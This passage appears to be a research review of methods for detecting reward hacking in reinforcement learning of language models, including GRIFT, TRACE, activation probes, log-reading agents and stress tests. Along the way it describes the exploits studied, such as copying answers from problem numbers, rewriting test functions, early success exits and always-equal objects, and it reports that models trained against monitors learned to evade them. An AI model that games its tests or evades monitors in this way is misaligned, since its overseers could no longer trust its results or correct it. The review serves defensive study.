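The tests of GRIFT used Big-Math, programming problems with a solution in the prompt, and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. AR-LSAT has no planted loophole, but a model can earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 labelled an answer as exploitation if the choice was right but the reasoning was faulty. These labels are less reliable than those from the answer-swap test, and many of the answers labelled as exploitation may be lucky guesses.

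The baselines were TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward, and a text monitor, which is a language model that reads the reasoning.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, steps 5 and 10 | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |

The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, because neither baseline had the 32 inspected examples. Still, simpler clustering did worse with the same kind of help. At step 5 on Big-Math, clusters of text embeddings scored 58% and clusters of hidden activity from the same five layers scored 65%. Exploiting and honest answers also had similar lengths, and their gradients had nearly the same average size (0.23 and 0.24), so the useful information seems to be in the gradient's direction. On the logic puzzles at step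 5, selecting layers instead of using adapters in every layer raised the F1 score from 73% to 83% and made the computation 3.6 times as fast.

On Big-Math, GRIFT worked at step 5, the earliest checkpoint tested, and exploitation became dominant only around step 20. But at step 5, according to the answer-swap test, 64% of the answers in the exploiting cluster and 20% of those in the honest cluster were already exploits. Since at least a fifth of all the answers were exploits, the result does not show that GRIFT can find an exploit while it is rare.

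At step 20, when 92% of the answers were exploits, the F1 score fell to 16%. The researchers explain that k-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it splits a large majority between the two. The score probably measures how well GRIFT found the few honest answers, since a random division into halves would score about 14% at finding those but about 65% at finding the exploits. The researchers consider this late stage less important because a developer would want to intervene earlier. However, the same tendency toward balanced clusters should also cause errors at the start of a run, when nearly all the answers are honest.

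### Inspection gives the clusters their meaning

K-means divides any set of answers into two clusters, whether or not some of them are exploits. In a run without exploits, the clusters might separate algebra from geometry. GRIFT relies only on inspection to link the clusters to exploitation. It labels the cluster with more honest-looking examples honest and the other exploiting, so even a run without exploits would get an "exploiting" cluster unless the inspector overruled the procedure.

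The inspector chose well between the clusters but sometimes misjudged how honest they were. On the programming problems, it labeled 94% to 100% of the inspected examples from the honest cluster as honest, but the answer-swap test found that only 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest. A developer who trusted the inspector's percentages would have missed many exploits. The two methods agreed better on mathematics at step 5, where they gave 84% and 80%.

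*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) offers a reason why gradients might form clusters. It defines a strategy as a group of attempts whose gradients are so similar that training tends to reinforce or suppress them together. If GRIFT's clusters are strategies in this sense, copying the problem number is one strategy, but two honest ways of solving a problem could just as easily form two clusters. On the logic puzzles, the fingerprints had formed three groups by step 25, and the F1 score fell because GRIFT sorted them into only two.

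### When exploits are rare

Even a detector that recognizes exploits well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of exploits and 10% of honest answers. The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers:

| Share of exploits | Exploits flagged | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 24% |
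| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 59% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 84% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a flag is right about 14% of the time when 2% of the answers are exploits and 89% of the time when half are. The F1 score also rises, reaching 84% when half are exploits. An F1 score from a checkpoint where exploitation is common is therefore a poor guide to how useful the detector would be at the start of a run. The 2% in the first row is close to the rate at which Qwen3-4B tried to replace the LeetCode tests before training.

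A developer could instead monitor the total share of flagged answers, which would be 10% without exploitation and 11.4% if 2% of the answers were exploits. With 10,000 answers, sampling noise would typically shift the share by only about 0.3 points, so the increase would be noticeable. But this works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant, and it may change as the model's honest answers change during training. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 11.4%, the share of flagged answers would be the same without any exploitation.

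### Training on the answers that pass

The researchers also used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploitation became dominant, at step 10 for mathematics and step 20 for code. They then sampled new answers to the training problems, kept those that earned the reward, removed suspected exploits, and trained on the rest with supervised learning. The table gives accuracy on test problems. For mathematics and code, an answer counts only if it passes the answer-swap test.

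| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early, no further training | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Then trained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Then trained on answers chosen with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Then trained on answers chosen with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

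GRIFT gave the best result of the three selection methods on every task. Its lead over TRACE was small enough to be chance in mathematics (about 9 of 440 test problems) and logic (7 of 230), but larger in code (21 of 271). The answer-swap test also gives direct evidence that GRIFT selected better data. In mathematics, 88% of the answers it chose passed the test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

Most of the improvement in mathematics comes from stopping early, since the model already scored 30.5% before any filtering and would have fallen to 5.7% if reinforcement learning had continued. The researchers could choose a good stopping point because they knew how common exploitation was at each checkpoint. A developer who didn't know about the loophole would have to find that point some other way.

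### Gradient norm and sharp optima

GRIFT discards the size of each answer's gradient. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead study the gradient norm, the length of the gradient of the average proxy reward. They argue that exploits often lie at sharp optima, where a small change in the parameters would lower the reward considerably. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score only if it is formatted in a particular way.

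1. Penalizing the gradient norm moves training towards flat optima, where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the proxy reward. This is a familiar result from supervised learning.
2. At a flat optimum, two similar answers from the model seldom receive very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually from one answer to a similar one, the proxy must be wrong about any similar pair that it scores very differently. Fewer such pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

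For the third step, they measure errors with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when a reward function is bad at predicting which of two answers is preferable. Suppose the true reward changes by at most c per unit of distance between answers. Let P be the probability that two answers from the model are at most δ apart but differ by more than K in proxy reward. If K is greater than cδ, then

$$\text{loss of proxy}-\text{loss of true reward}\;\ge\;2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(c\delta)\big)^2P,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

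With K = 3, cδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the proxy's loss is at least 0.022 above that of the true reward.

The proof assumes that answers are points in a continuous space, that the model draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, and that the proxy reward is smooth. But language models choose discrete tokens, and it's unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 13" are worded almost identically, but only one can be right. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing meaning instead of wording, but they acknowledge that a reward for exact correctness may still not be smooth.

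They also acknowledge a more important gap, which is that the inequality shows that sharp differences imply errors but doesn't show that a proxy without them is accurate. A proxy could be wrong in the same way about a whole region of similar answers. Penalizing the gradient norm could then encourage exploitation, and a low norm would be falsely reassuring. Ackermann and colleagues know of no proxy reward with this property, but the replaceable test function may come close. Once a model has replaced the tests, almost any program earns the full reward, so small changes to the program don't affect it.

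### Experiments with the gradient norm

To test the link between gradient norm and reward accuracy, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a second reward model, trained on the large model's preferences, served as the proxy. A penalty kept the Pythia model close to a reference copy, which the researchers periodically replaced with the current model. After each replacement, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. When the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss all fell.

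They then penalized the gradient norm directly by maximizing

$$J-\gamma\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives test accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, after training Qwen2.5 models. A fixed rule checked the answers in one setting, and a language model judged them in the other. The usual alternative is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

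| Method | Fixed rule, 0.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge had access to the correct answers, but the models trained without a penalty still learned to exploit it with extra brackets and HTML tags. The larger model had solved 37.5% of the problems before training and lost nearly all of that ability through exploitation. The smaller model's gradient norm rose as exploitation began.

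This rise is the closest thing here to a warning that requires no labels, but other events can cause it too. In the summarization experiment, the gradient norm was highest while the reward was rising quickly after each replacement. Ackermann and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the gradient tends to grow with the variance of the rewards. That variance rises and falls in the same way whether the model is learning the intended solution or an exploit. A low norm could therefore mean that the model now uses an exploit in all its responses.

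Training can also become unstable when the verifier has no loophole. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu et al., 2026) describes a problem that is especially common in mixture-of-experts models. The software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This adds an unintended term to the training objective, and the mismatch can grow until performance declines. Such instabilities often come with an abnormal gradient norm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical reinforcement learning guide, lists gradient norm spikes among general warnings that appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. A spike is therefore a reason to inspect a run, but it doesn't identify the cause.

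### The direction of weight updates

The gradient norm shows how strongly training pushes on the weights, but not in which direction. To study the direction, researchers take the total change in a weight matrix since the start of training and split it into simple components with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one direction v_i in the layer's input and changes the output along one direction u_i. σ_i is the component's size, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest.

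In ordinary reinforcement learning, the largest component of each weight-update matrix seems to matter most. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only this component, rescaled it, and recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Its direction also followed a nearly straight path during training, though it shifted often in some parts of the models. Supervised fine-tuning showed neither pattern, so a detector that relies on a stable direction would apply only to reinforcement learning.

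Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested whether exploitation disturbs this path. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Big-Math with and without the answers in the problem numbers. For each matrix, they measured the cosine similarity between the main output direction u₁ at step 20 and at step 80. In the clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) for nearly all types of matrix. In the exploiting run, the average was about 0.2 lower (about 53 degrees), and in the least stable layers the similarity was sometimes below 0.1. The difference remained when they compared the five largest components instead of one.

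This measurement responds slowly because it uses the total change since the start. For example, if the weights move one unit per step, first east and then north, the similarity between the total movements at steps 20 and 80 is 0.32 when the turn comes at step 20, but 0.95 when it comes at step 60. In ordinary training with the loophole, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, so exploitation was probably dominant well before step 80. The comparison shows a difference after that point but does not test whether the direction changes early enough to serve as a warning.

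### Keeping the weights on a trusted path

Deng, Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent the change in direction. They first trained briefly on clean data with supervised learning and took the K main output directions of the resulting weight change. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with its projection onto those directions:

$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that were larger in the clean training. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole:

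| Method | Highest value | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient norm penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both methods that favour flat optima only delayed the collapse. Copying the number works on every problem, so it may be a flat optimum that is wrong, which would be an example of the gap in the argument by Ackermann and colleagues. This is a guess, because Deng, Huang and colleagues did not measure how flat this solution is.

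The projection delayed exploitation much longer. With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the level typical of exploitation within 400 steps, and with K = 5 or 10 it stayed below that level for 200 steps. But restricting the weights to so few directions may slow all learning, including learning to exploit. The researchers did not compare their method with a projection onto the same number of random directions, which would show how much the choice of directions matters. The method also needs data known to be free of the loophole.

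### Would any change of strategy look the same?

A model that starts copying answers stops doing much of the work it did before, so a change in the direction its weights move is unsurprising. A legitimate change of method, such as switching from reasoning in words to writing code, could have the same effect. The clean run is not a good control for this, because nothing suggests that the model changed methods during it. A better control would be a clean run in which the model had to learn a second legitimate method partway through.

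Other work suggests that changes in update direction are not specific to exploitation. In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each update overlaps with the strongest input and output directions of the pretrained weights. In runs without a planted loophole, repeated spikes in this overlap often came before a decline in validation accuracy. Accuracy also fell when they increased the overlapping part of an update while keeping its total size the same, so the overlap can itself reduce accuracy. An unusual direction would therefore give a developer reason to worry about the run, but not specifically about the reward.

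It is also unclear how straight an ordinary run's path is. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most weights moved almost linearly, even when a high learning rate made training unstable and lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 30%. A steady direction therefore does not guarantee a healthy run. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) used the first ten checkpoints to predict the next five and found that a straight line predicted more than half of the parameter updates poorly. The results may differ because fitting a line to a completed path is easier than predicting where the path will go next.

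Deng, Huang and colleagues describe their study of one model and one task as preliminary. The onset of exploitation varied a lot in the *SimHack* runs of Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, so runs with the same loophole could be at very different stages by step 80. To judge whether a difference of 0.2 is unusual, we would need to know how much the similarity varies between clean runs with different seeds, and between exploiting runs with different onsets.

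## Detectors built on outputs, reasoning and activations

With one saved checkpoint, a developer can sample the model's answers, read its reasoning and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Signals from the learning dynamics, such as gradients and weight updates, add little if these checks find exploits just as early and reliably.

The simplest check is a rule that searches the output. In the LeetCode environment, searching for a new definition of run_tests() finds every attempt to replace the tests, but only someone who knows about that loophole would write that rule. A monitor that reads the text is more general, but it can miss an exploit if the written reasoning looks honest.

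### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE, one of the baselines in the GRIFT experiments, does not depend on whether the reasoning looks honest. Wang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They assume that a model exploits a loophole because this is easier than solving the task. If so, a model that is exploiting a loophole should be able to give its final answer before writing most of its reasoning. The method has four steps.

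1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample five answers and record the share that earn the reward. For code, sample one program and record the share of tests it passes.
4. Plot these results against the fraction of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

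If R(u) is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction u of its reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 R(u)\,du$$

Three invented responses show how this works:

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, solved honestly | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hard problem, copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Easy problem, solved honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

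TRACE flags a response whose score is higher than the model's average score before training. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would correctly flag the copied answer and wrongly flag the answer to the easy problem.

In one of the real examples, a puzzle about a horse that collects carrots on a chessboard, the problem number was replaced with the answer, 0. The exploiting model's reasoning reached 2 carrots, then expressed doubt and changed the answer to 0. Reasoning length would not have revealed the exploit, because it changed similarly in runs with and without the loophole.

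### Gains over text monitors

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on four planted loopholes. In mathematics, the model could copy the problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". They report that TRACE improved on a 72-billion-parameter text monitor by more than 65% in mathematics, and on a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% in programming.

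When one model that exploits a loophole answered mathematics problems with and without it, TRACE's F1 score was close to 100%, compared with about 70% for the text monitor. On code, TRACE scored about 60% and the text monitor scored below 10%. TRACE also scored above 80% when only a quarter of the training problems revealed the answer.

In the GRIFT experiments, by contrast, TRACE scored at most 53% on mathematics at steps 5 and 10. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues began their mathematics test only after the exploiting model's reward had passed that of a model trained without the loophole. Many of their honest examples also came from problems with nothing to copy. Their results show that TRACE can detect an established exploit, but not that it can detect a new one.

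Text monitors may do better when an exploit takes more work. In another experiment, the researchers replaced an answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn the exploit, but the largest text monitor caught the exploit more easily because the model wrote out the calculation. We expect TRACE to be less sensitive in such cases, since the model needs part of its reasoning to exploit the loophole.

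Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They divided the responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare them. The language model found that the problem numbers contained the answers. However, Wang and colleagues had already told it that exploiting cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can discover a loophole nobody suspects.

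### Easy problems solved honestly

TRACE and prediction depth both assume that a shortcut needs less computation than the intended solution. Prediction depth measures that computation in layers, and TRACE measures it by how much of the written reasoning the model needs. Both can give false positives on easy problems, which need little computation even when the model solves them properly.

The threshold partly accounts for this, because the model mostly solves easier problems before training and its average score already reflects them. But if training teaches the model to keep writing after it knows the answer, its TRACE scores will rise even without an exploit. Wang and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and word puzzles. They suggest measuring how much scores rise on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the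 threshold, but leave this for future work.

The clean runs are somewhat reassuring, because TRACE scores stayed flat with the main training algorithm and fell with GRPO. Learning to solve these mathematics problems honestly therefore did not raise the average score above the threshold. A clean run on much easier problems would be a stricter test. TRACE also needs some reasoning to cut, and in one of the programming settings it could not score the smallest model, which skipped its reasoning altogether.

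### A direction for shortcuts

Activations may contain information that the text does not. To look for it, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a support worker is scored by the number of tickets closed. The first sentence proposes closing tickets without fixing anything, and the second proposes fixing the underlying problem. They ran both sentences through the model and averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs:

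$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+-h_i^-)$$

Here h⁺ is the activation at the end of the shortcut sentence, h⁻ is the activation at the end of the other sentence, and N is 60. A rollout's score is the dot product of its activation with d. The shortcut sentence scored higher in all 20 remaining pairs.

The average score rose during training with access to the tests, as did the share of rollouts that rewrote them, but it stayed stable during training without access. A random exploiting rollout scored higher than a random non-exploiting one 97.0% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions representing wordiness, formality and code style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked exploitation less closely than the score did.

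The direction barely changed during training, so a developer could compute it in advance, without any examples of rewritten tests. This is its main advantage, since a simple search of the output would find the rewritten tests just as well. Several of the sentence pairs describe someone gaming a metric, so they are not entirely neutral.

Wu and Tang also compared the direction with a text monitor for preventing exploitation. In some runs they lowered the reward of rollouts with high shortcut scores, and in others they penalized rollouts that a language model judged to be exploiting the tests. For Phi-4-mini, the final exploitation rate was 24.9% with the direction, 31.6% with the judge and 99.9% with neither. For Llama, the rates were 15.1%, 23.6% and 78.9%. The direction reduced exploitation more in both models, but the judge achieved most of the same reduction.

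### A monitor prepared before the exploit appears

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on a model that almost never exploited its tests and used it on a later version that often did. The original model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, exploited flaws in a programming test in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, a search of the outputs found 970 responses that did so. The model could exploit the test by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, ending the test program early with a success code, or altering the test report.

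Another language model wrote about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code. About half used one of these exploits, and the rest either rejected one or never mentioned any. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the examples through the original model and trained the monitor on its activations. They call their approach representational effective theory, by analogy with physics, where temperature describes a gas without tracking each molecule. The monitor compresses the activations up to token t into 128 numbers, z_t, and trains on two objectives at once:

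$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}$$

The first term favors numbers whose current values let the monitor predict their values at the next token. The second term makes the first of the 128 numbers indicate exploitation, and λ sets how much weight the labels get. A linear probe is simpler because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations at one token.

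On 553 responses from the later model, the monitor flagged all 278 exploiting responses and 14 of the other 275. It outperformed a linear probe trained on the same examples, both on whole responses and on individual tokens. The two differed less when used to lower rewards during training. With either one, exploitation stayed near zero across three seeds, and success on the programming problems was similar.

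The test cannot show that the monitor finds exploits an output check would miss, because fixed rules had labelled the responses by searching the final code for the three known exploits. The training examples also described the same three exploits, and the results come from one update of one model.

Early in a run, when exploits are rare, most of the monitor's flags would be false alarms. Some might still be useful, because 10 of the 14 false alarms in the test contained reasoning about an exploit.

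Training directly against the monitor's scores also made the monitor less useful. By step 720, known exploits no longer triggered the original alarm when the researchers ran them through the trained model. Penalizing visible signs of exploitation can make the exploitation less visible. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models learned to evade highly accurate monitors.

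### When the output is enough

A small 2026 experiment compared a probe with output checks. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from a grader that also accepted a wrong answer shown in the prompt. Within about five steps, the model was copying that answer every time. A linear probe ranked copied answers above honest ones 99.8% of the time, but checking whether the answer matched the one in the prompt was right every time. The probe was only slightly better than chance before the model began to write.

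When required to show its working, the model solved the problems honestly instead of disguising its exploit better, so the experiment did not test a probe in the case where it would be most useful. The experiment used one tiny model and one seed per setting, but it illustrates that a probe has to outperform the simplest check of the output, not just achieve a high detection score.

### Reading the log of a whole run

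An output check is harder to write when a judge rewards style. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, and the exploit becomes obvious only when nearly every answer praises itself. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, therefore gave a language model agent the log of a whole training run. The agent had access to the training step, prompt, answer, score and rubric, but not the clean reward or the planted bonus.

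The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, and counts how often it appears. It then narrows down the step at which the shortcut began to spread and inspects high-scoring answers. If no explanation survives these checks, it raises no alarm. The next table compares the best version of the agent with a text monitor that judges each step separately:

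| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Agent | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly phrases | 68 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's onset estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the fixed format, whose true onset is uncertain. The text monitor still missed three runs when it was also given the scores. General coding agents given the same logs found the exploit in all six runs but dated it less accurately. This suggests that comparing answers over time reveals the exploit, although these agents could also run their own calculations.

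This is good evidence that a run's history can reveal more than checking single answers, but it does not yet show that the agent can give early warning. The agent could read answers from long after the onset, which a developer deciding whether to stop a run at step 75 would not have. All six runs also contained an exploit, so the comparison does not measure the agent's false alarm rate.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

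If a model exploits a loophole once in a million attempts, ordinary sampling will almost never show it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling. The researchers start the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, then correct for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself:

$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

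Here m is the number of attempts, and E is 1 if an attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening text is y, which has probability p under the model and q under its source. Suppose 20% of the openings lead to an exploit, and the model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write each of those openings. The estimated rate is then 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000.

To get natural-sounding openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploiting solutions without any reasoning, then let this copy write its own reasoning. They tested the estimates while GPT-OSS-20B learned exploits through supervised fine-tuning:

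| Checkpoint | Estimated exploitation rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and some later ones were above 100%, so a low estimate does not prove that a run is safe. One reason the early estimates were too low is that the openings describe a deliberate exploit, while many early exploits seemed accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploiting responses contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

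The trend in the estimates was more useful than the rate. Their slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases where exploitation later exceeded 10% from ten where it did not. The separation was no better than chance when an unrelated language model wrote the openings. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models that never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from one that did. EleutherAI considers the task too easy and has not tested the method in reinforcement learning.

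### Asking the model about its tests

Beigi and colleagues look for an ability that develops before exploitation becomes common. They call it Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME) and divide it into three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference.

At each checkpoint, they show the model the same problems and solutions and ask it about each part. Two other language models score its replies from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stay the same, changes in the scores cannot come from changes in what the model writes for the programming problems.

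In a run with a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12%. The three abilities rose in the order listed above before exploitation became frequent. Beigi and colleagues report that a checkpoint's score improved predictions of when exploitation would begin and how severe it would become, over using the current exploitation rate alone.

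At least the first two parts of the PRIME score could rise without any exploitation, because a good programmer also needs to know whether a solution is correct and whether the tests will accept it. The score also stayed high when the researchers switched to a correct reward and exploitation fell, and exploitation quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that image networks could keep a shortcut after learning the core feature. A high score may therefore reveal a risk that is not visible in the outputs, but it does not show that the model is currently exploiting anything.

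### Changing the format or the content

A more direct check is to change an answer and score it again. The Evaluator Stress Test of Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, makes two kinds of change. One alters the format but keeps the meaning, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The other alters the content but keeps the format. If Δ_f and Δ_c are the average drops in score, the test statistic is

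$$G=\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f+\Delta_c+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the score depends mostly on format. For one good summary, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so G was about 0.35. For a repetitive summary full of bullet points, they were 0.31 and −0.12, because changing the content raised the score. The formula then gives about 1.6, although the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1.

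In 15 reinforcement learning environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots, the method had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The changes in these environments affect things like the simulated physics. For language models, the paper reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures are for its best combination of task and judge. The simple averages over all eight combinations are about 72% and 76%.

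Akter and colleagues also report that the median warning came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Their example comes from a companion detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, so it needs both.

The stress test needs only one checkpoint, but a developer has to choose which features to change. The same idea should work for replaced tests. If a developer deliberately breaks a program's solution and the program still passes, something is wrong with the tests.

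### What each detector needs

Searching the output would have been enough to find the planted programming exploits once someone knew what to look for. A run's history was most useful with biased judges, where single answers looked harmless. The researchers knew the exploit in both settings, and we know of no study that compares these detectors on the same runs when the researchers don't know the exploits. The table includes GRIFT for comparison.

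| Detector | What it needs | When it works | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | A known exploit | From the first attempt | Planted exploits in arithmetic and code |
| TRACE | Written reasoning, the grader and the starting model | When the exploit is established and honest solutions take longer | Planted loopholes in mathematics and code |
| GRIFT | Gradients and a few inspected answers | When exploits and honest answers are both common | Mathematics, code and logic puzzles |
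| Shortcut direction | Activations and pairs of example sentences | As exploitation spreads | Rewritten tests, mainly in two small models |
| Representational effective theory | Activations and written examples of expected exploits | While the model writes a response | One 20-billion-parameter model with three known exploits |
| Log-reading agent | Answers and scores from a whole run | After the exploit has changed many answers | Six runs with a biased judge |
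| Importance sampling | Example exploits, a fine-tuned copy and several checkpoints | Early, for trends but not for rates | Supervised fine-tuning on programming exploits |
| PRIME | Fixed solutions, including exploits, and language models to score the replies | Before exploitation is frequent | Programming with flawed tests |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Features to change and repeated scoring | When the score already depends on those features | 15 reinforcement learning environments and four language tasks |
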